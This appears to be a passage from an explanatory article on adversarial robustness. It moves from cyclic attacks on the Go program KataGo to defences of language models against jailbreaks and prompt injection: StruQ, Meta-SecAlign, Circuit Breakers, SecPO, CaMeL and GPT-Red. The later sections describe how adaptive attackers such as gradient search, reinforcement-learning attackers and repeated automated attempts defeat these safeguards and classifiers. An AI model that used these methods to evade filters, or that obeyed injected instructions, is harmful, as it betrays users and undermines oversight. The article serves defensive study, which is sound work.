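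Wu's explanation is that cyclic positions vary in too many ways. The ring can be large or small and enclose different kinds of empty space, and the groups inside and outside it can have more or fewer free points. Ordinary fights vary just as much, but self-play produces many of them and very few rings. An adversary needs only one combination that the network misjudges, and once it finds one, it gains little by searching for others. Training on that combination removes one flaw but may leave many more.

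### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle of attack and retraining nine times, starting from the undefended 2022 network and the original adversary. In each round, KataGo first trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the new KataGo. This resembles the min-max problem of adversarial training, with a trained opponent in place of PGD. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

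The retrained networks quickly learned to beat the current adversary and could still beat earlier ones. With a moderate amount of search, the final network lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. It had also become slightly weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the undefended network at 4,096 visits.

An adversary trained against this final network in the ninth round won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it and all the earlier adversaries took 26% as much compute as training the network. To test an attacker without this history, Tseng and colleagues took a version of the original adversary from before it had learned the cyclic attack and trained it directly against the final network. It found its own cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, using under 5% of the network's training compute.

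That percentage makes the defence look worse than it was, because most of the victim's compute had gone into learning ordinary Go. The defence, including the original adversary, added about 6,600 GPU-days. The fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, or 21% of that, which is still much less compute than the defence used, but by a factor of about five rather than twenty.

KataGo clearly does not meet the first definition. The fresh adversary leaves many of its stones one move from capture. KataGo could capture some of them, but instead it fills its ring's last free point and loses the ring. Tseng and colleagues say an amateur could avoid the mistakes behind all these attacks virtually every time. All nine adversaries also used cyclic attacks, with differences that hardly matter to a human defender, so nine rounds of training did not teach KataGo to defend against cyclic attacks in general.

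### A different architecture

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so most of their layers combined information only from neighbouring points. In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, Wu suggested that such a network learns to judge a group's safety by passing counts of free points from stone to stone. This method works in more than 99.9% of cases but could fail when the stones form a loop. He was more than 70% confident that this tendency, together with the shortage of examples, was the main cause.

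Tseng and colleagues tested the first part of this explanation by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch use information from all the others. Trained from scratch by self-play, it reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. With twice as many visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

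The original adversary, which had never encountered the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. That rate is low, but remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. The extra training took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer. The result therefore gives little evidence about robustness to attackers with much less compute, but it shows that the weakness does not depend on convolutional layers. A deeper transformer might do better, although this one misjudged a cyclic position even on an 11 × 11 board. Tseng and colleagues also cite *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), whose hybrid of the two architectures was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

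Researchers now suspect self-play, because a program whose only opponent is itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. One alternative is to train against a varied population of opponents, often called a league, but this may leave weaknesses too. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), newly trained opponents in a two-player game learned to beat every agent tested, including the league-trained ones, more than half the time.

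### Harder attacks at high search

More search helped the defended networks most. Against the nine-round network, the fresh adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The win rate of another new adversary, which began each game by passing several times, fell from 91% to 5%. By contrast, the original adversary still won 72% of games against the undefended network at ten million visits.

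Part of this difference may come from the attackers' training. Wang and colleagues trained the original adversary against KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, but Tseng and colleagues stopped at about a thousand visits or fewer, because each training game takes more compute when KataGo searches longer. Tseng and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions when an adversary stops improving. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before suddenly finding a strategy that worked at high search.

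None of the defended networks met the third definition, because the strongest adversaries kept winning even when the networks used a lot of search. As a baseline, Tseng and colleagues measured how much extra search KataGo needs to beat a copy of itself with a fixed number of visits. KataGo needed more extra search than that to beat the strongest adversaries, even though they are far weaker players.

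### The cost of finding failures

Over the nine rounds, retraining KataGo took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Finding a new attack thus took far more compute than defending against a known one. This may be one reason PGD training has held up better on images, where a new attack takes only a few gradient steps. KataGo trained against only nine adversaries, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that attack methods that need less compute would let a defender train against many more. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, a 2025 work, describes one candidate, MADRID, which doesn't train an adversary and instead looks for situations in which game-playing agents fail.

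Searching for failures can take far less work when the attacker controls only the starting conditions. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand and a simulated car that had learned to drive. The humanoid typically fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so an evaluator would need over 300,000 random tests, more than the number of training episodes, for a 95% chance of seeing one fall. Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict failures from records of the agent's earlier, weaker versions, then tested the starting conditions it rated most dangerous. In the median case, this found a failure in 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing for the humanoid and 198 times fewer for the car. They could also estimate how often the agent fails in ordinary use by giving each failure less weight the more the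 search had favoured its starting condition. They needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000 to get within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% confidence. The method assumes that weak and strong versions of an agent fail in similar ways. That may not hold in Go, where Wang and colleagues found that an adversary trained against an early version of KataGo did poorly against later ones.

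### KataGo since 2024

In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the cyclic positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because some unusual combination of a large ring and other features will still defeat the network. He says people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, while networks seem to need examples of nearly every variation.

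KataGo has since adopted transformers for their playing strength. Its May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), list experimental support for training them, and by August KataGo had released transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither source reports a test against cyclic attacks. The 2024 experiment suggests that the new architecture will not remove the weakness by itself, but these networks are much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked and could be harder to exploit.

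## Language models trained to resist known attacks

The rules of Go settle whether KataGo has lost, but people often have to judge whether a language model has failed. An attacker can also send a language model almost any text. Developers have mostly tried to defend language models the same way, with adversarial training.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used adversarial training on a deliberately simple task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A separate classifier had to block the new sentence if a character got hurt in it. The researchers hoped to build a system that never let such a sentence through.

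They trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then replaced some of these with passages meant to fool it:

- 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand
- 12,514 paraphrases of these, which the language model GPT-3 produced
- 4,904 that contractors rewrote with the help of software

Ziegler and colleagues then timed how long contractors took, on average, to find a new failure.

| Contractors | Original classifier | After adversarial training |
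|---|---|---|
| Working without the software | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Working with the software | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

After adversarial training, finding a failure took about twice as long, but the classifier made no fewer mistakes on ordinary passages. At a strict threshold, which also blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences, it missed 2 of 2,447 injuries both before and after training. With so few errors, the test could not have detected an improvement.

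In September 2022, Redwood Research published a follow-up, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which called the tone of its first announcement "too positive". After about 40 minutes with the software, one researcher had written an extremely violent sentence that the classifier rated 99.9% likely to be harmless. Redwood Research also suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' passages. If so, it had learned to recognise the attack but had learned little about injuries, much like the image classifiers that learned to recognise FGSM's pattern.

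The follow-up attributes the poor results more to the procedure than to adversarial training itself. The contractors had to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the training data contained few blatant ones. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted passages, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. The classifier was too small to learn even the examples it had. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it classified more than 99% of the software-assisted validation passages as safe, although contractors had labelled about two thirds of them as injuries.

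### Three defences and their first results

Later work focuses on two threats. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model produce harmful content. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in something the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which can send messages or change files.

In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) used reserved symbols to separate the application's instructions from the data, and filtered those symbols out of the data. They then trained the model on examples in which the data contained an extra instruction and the correct response ignored it. Hand-written injections succeeded less than 2% of the time. GCG, a gradient-guided search that the training had not included, succeeded 58% of the time against a Llama model, down from 97%. Chen and colleagues described the system as not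 yet fully secure.

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on pairs of answers, one to the user's request and one to an unrelated request pasted into the data, and taught it to prefer the first. The pasted requests followed simple fixed templates. Their main test was AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent encounters injections while using tools such as a calendar or a messaging service. The training reduced the success rate of the benchmark's fixed injections against the 70-billion-parameter version from 14.7% to 1.9%.

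Circuit Breakers is a defence against jailbreaks. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, presented it as an alternative to adversarial training, because it trains on harmful outputs instead of attacks. With h for the original model's internal activations and h′ for the retrained model's, the method minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

- on harmful text, ReLU(cos(h, h′))
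- on ordinary text, ‖h − h′‖

The first term reaches zero once the new activations are at right angles to the old ones, which disrupts the computation that would have produced the harmful text. The second keeps the model's other behaviour the same. This training reduced the share of harmful requests that a Llama-3 model complied with from 38.1% to 3.8%, averaged over nine attacks and a test with no attack.

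Zou and colleagues also tested a Mistral model that another team had trained against GCG. The training protected the model mainly against that attack. GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against it, compared with 88.7% against an ordinary Mistral model. A different attack, which used prompts written by another language model, succeeded 68.7% of the time against the trained model and 85.8% against the ordinary one.

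The first serious challenge to Circuit Breakers came within weeks. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) achieved a 100% attack success rate by altering the numbers that represent the input inside the model. An ordinary user cannot alter these numbers, and Schwinn acknowledged that the result might not apply to realistic attackers.

### The same defences under adaptive attack

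*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences for language models, including these three. Several of the researchers had helped to break image defences in 2018 and 2020, and they argued that evaluation had since got worse, because most new defences were tested only against a fixed list of old attacks. They used two kinds of automated attacker on the three trained defences, and neither could read the model's parameters. One was a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which received scores based on the target's output probabilities and had 32 sessions of five attempts each per test case. The other was an automated search, which saw only the target's outputs and had up to 800 attempts per task.

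| Defence | Success in the original evaluation | Attacker in 2025 | Success in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StruQ | under 2% by hand, 58% with GCG | Reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% with fixed injections | Search | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3.8% on average | Reinforcement learning | 100% |

The rise from 2% to 96% reflects both a better attacker and many more attempts. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, an attacker with 800 attempts would be almost certain to succeed at least once. Repeating one fixed injection does not give independent attempts, so this calculation doesn't explain the whole rise, but it shows why a low success rate per attempt gives little protection when an attacker can easily make many attempts.

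Nasr and colleagues concluded that Meta-SecAlign gives "essentially no protection" against adaptive attackers, although their measurements suggest a small benefit. The median successful search needed 37 attempts against Meta-SecAlign and 14 against the Llama model it was built from. The training also reduced the success rate of fixed injections from 35% to 5% of the 80 tasks. It would therefore help against a careless attacker, but an attacker who automates the search can easily make 37 attempts.

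They also ran a public contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attempted 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison favours the people, since many of them worked on each combination and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two. Even so, the result suggests that automated testing alone is inadequate for text, whereas people would not be expected to match PGD on images.

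Nasr and colleagues' explanation is that these defences were trained on fixed or weak attacks, while PGD training searches for a new attack at every step. This explanation fits StruQ and Meta-SecAlign well, but it fits Circuit Breakers less well because that method was meant to work without any knowledge of the attack.

### Why the image methods do not carry over

PGD needs small steps, but text is made of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. A gradient can suggest a promising replacement token, but the attacker still has to try it. The standard form of GCG runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the fastest attacks of this type take about a minute of GPU time per example, which makes them hard to use in training.

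Text also has no equivalent of the ε-ball. Changing "pay Anna" to "pay Anne" alters one letter and changes what the agent should do, while a complete paraphrase may change nothing. Research on prompt injection therefore limits where the attacker can write, but not what they can write. In StruQ's threat model, the attacker may replace the data with any text but cannot change the application's instructions. This rule is clear and realistic, but it leaves a verifier with an unlimited set of inputs that has no centre or radius from which to compute bounds. In a jailbreak, the attacker writes the user's whole message, so even the limit on where they can write disappears.

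A computer can check exactly whether an attack on an image classifier worked. When the target is a language model, another language model usually judges whether the answer is harmful, and that model makes mistakes too. Nasr and colleagues found that their automated attackers sometimes raised their scores by exploiting the scoring method without achieving the attack's real goal, so the researchers checked every reported success by hand.

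Simple rules can also be wrong. One benchmark counts an injection as successful if a particular word appears in the answer, so "indicate" counts as a mention of "cat". Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 answers by hand for *SecPO* and found that this rule had wrongly counted 67 of them as successes. They instead required nine separate verdicts from three language models to agree, and found no errors in the same sample. Agents are somewhat easier to judge, because software can check whether the agent sent an email or deleted a file.

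### What can be guaranteed for text

Ziegler and colleagues could not use certificates for their story filter because nobody had a formal definition of an injury. A proof about a language model requires a property that a computer can check and a set of input changes small enough to cover.

Erase-and-check meets both conditions. It takes a filter that flags harmful prompts and protects it against text added to the end of a prompt. It runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version made by removing between 1 and d tokens from the end, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request that the filter flags, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the procedure still rejects the prompt. The proof holds for every suffix of up to d tokens, however the attacker finds it.

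This takes only d + 1 runs of the filter for suffixes. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose which 20 to remove. Zou and colleagues mention the large amount of computation as a drawback. The guarantee also doesn't cover a paraphrased request or one that the filter would have missed anyway, and every extra run is another chance to reject a harmless prompt.

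A different kind of guarantee comes from software around the model. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, plans the agent's actions from the user's request before the agent reads any untrusted text. It also enforces rules about where data may go, for example to stop a private file from reaching an outside address. For the plan, the guaranteed property is

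plan(request, d) = plan(request) for every untrusted text d.

No limit on d is needed, because the planner never receives it. Nasr and colleagues therefore left CaMeL out of their tests, since an attack on this type of system was bound to fail in most of their chosen scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues note that systems that fix an agent's plan in advance suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce how much the agent gets done. If a user asks an agent to carry out the steps listed in an email, the system can't fix the plan before reading the email. AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, consists of tasks in which the agent is supposed to change what it does next based on what it reads. A fixed plan also doesn't make the content trustworthy. If the user asks for a summary of a web page, the agent will take exactly the planned steps, but text on the page could still make the summary false.

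### Training against stronger attacks

By 2026, developers had moved on from fixed templates. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), it is now common in industry to run an automated attacker against a model and then train the model on the attacks that succeed.

The most favourable published result comes from *SecPO*. During training, a language model proposed prompt injections against the current version of the model being trained, another model scored the results, and the best of 240 attempts was kept for each example. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way took 18 hours on 16 GPUs.

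Chen and colleagues also changed the loss. Let y₁ be the answer to the user's request and y₂ the answer to the injected one. With π for the model in training, π₀ for the model before training and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), both Meta-SecAlign and SecPO minimise −log σ(m), where

m = β · [ log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) ].

In both methods π reads the injected text. Meta-SecAlign lets π₀ read it too, whereas SecPO gives π₀ the clean text.

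The difference matters because the original model is vulnerable to injections. Suppose it gives y₁ and y₂ probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 when the input contains the injection, and 0.99 and 0.01 when it doesn't. Partway through training, the new model gives each response a probability of 0.5 on the injected input, so it still follows the injection half the time. With β = 1, Meta-SecAlign's loss is already down to 0.11 because the new model is much better than the original on that input, while SecPO's loss is 4.6 because the new model is still far from behaving as if the injection were absent.

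Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model. The figures are attack success rates.

| Test | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed injections | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo, search with 800 attempts | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Text tasks, search with 800 attempts | 100.0% | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Text tasks, reinforcement learning, 10 attempts | 98.1% | 94.0% | 1.8% |

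In the second row, the search attack from *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded on 7 of 80 tasks instead of 63. The training had used none of these attack methods, and average scores on six benchmarks of ordinary ability hardly changed (88.9% before and 89.1% after). These are the developers' own tests, but Chawin Sitawarin, who ran the search attack in 2025, is a co-author.

The result also qualifies the explanation that Nasr and colleagues gave. The Qwen model trained on a fixed collection of injections that the search had found against the smaller Llama model rather than against Qwen itself, and most of the benefit carried over. Weak training attacks may therefore have been a bigger problem than fixed ones. The main threat model assumes that attackers cannot read the parameters, which suits a model behind an online service better than one that anyone can download.

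OpenAI has used the same approach on a much larger scale. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model trained against a changing group of defenders, using as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs. In a test against GPT-5.1, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, whereas human testers had done better in 2025. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate training attacks for GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for these injections, it failed one sixth as often as the best model from four months earlier, with no loss of general ability.

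The 0.05% figure was measured against the attacker that supplied the training data. KataGo also learned to beat the adversaries it trained against, but then lost to new ones. The Decoder reports that about 3.8% of a set of stronger injections still succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker with hundreds of attempts would probably succeed several times.

Outside researchers have tested two other models from the same family, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) report that two published attacks never succeeded against either model, but that a stronger automated attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra.

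Government institutes now take part in such testing. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a large public competition to attack AI agents. Its AI centre analysed the competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers. The UK institute has also tested OpenAI's safeguards and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by fixing software and, in some cases, further training the classifiers that monitor its models. It then tested the improved monitoring on the jailbreaks the institute had found, so the published improvement again concerns known attacks.
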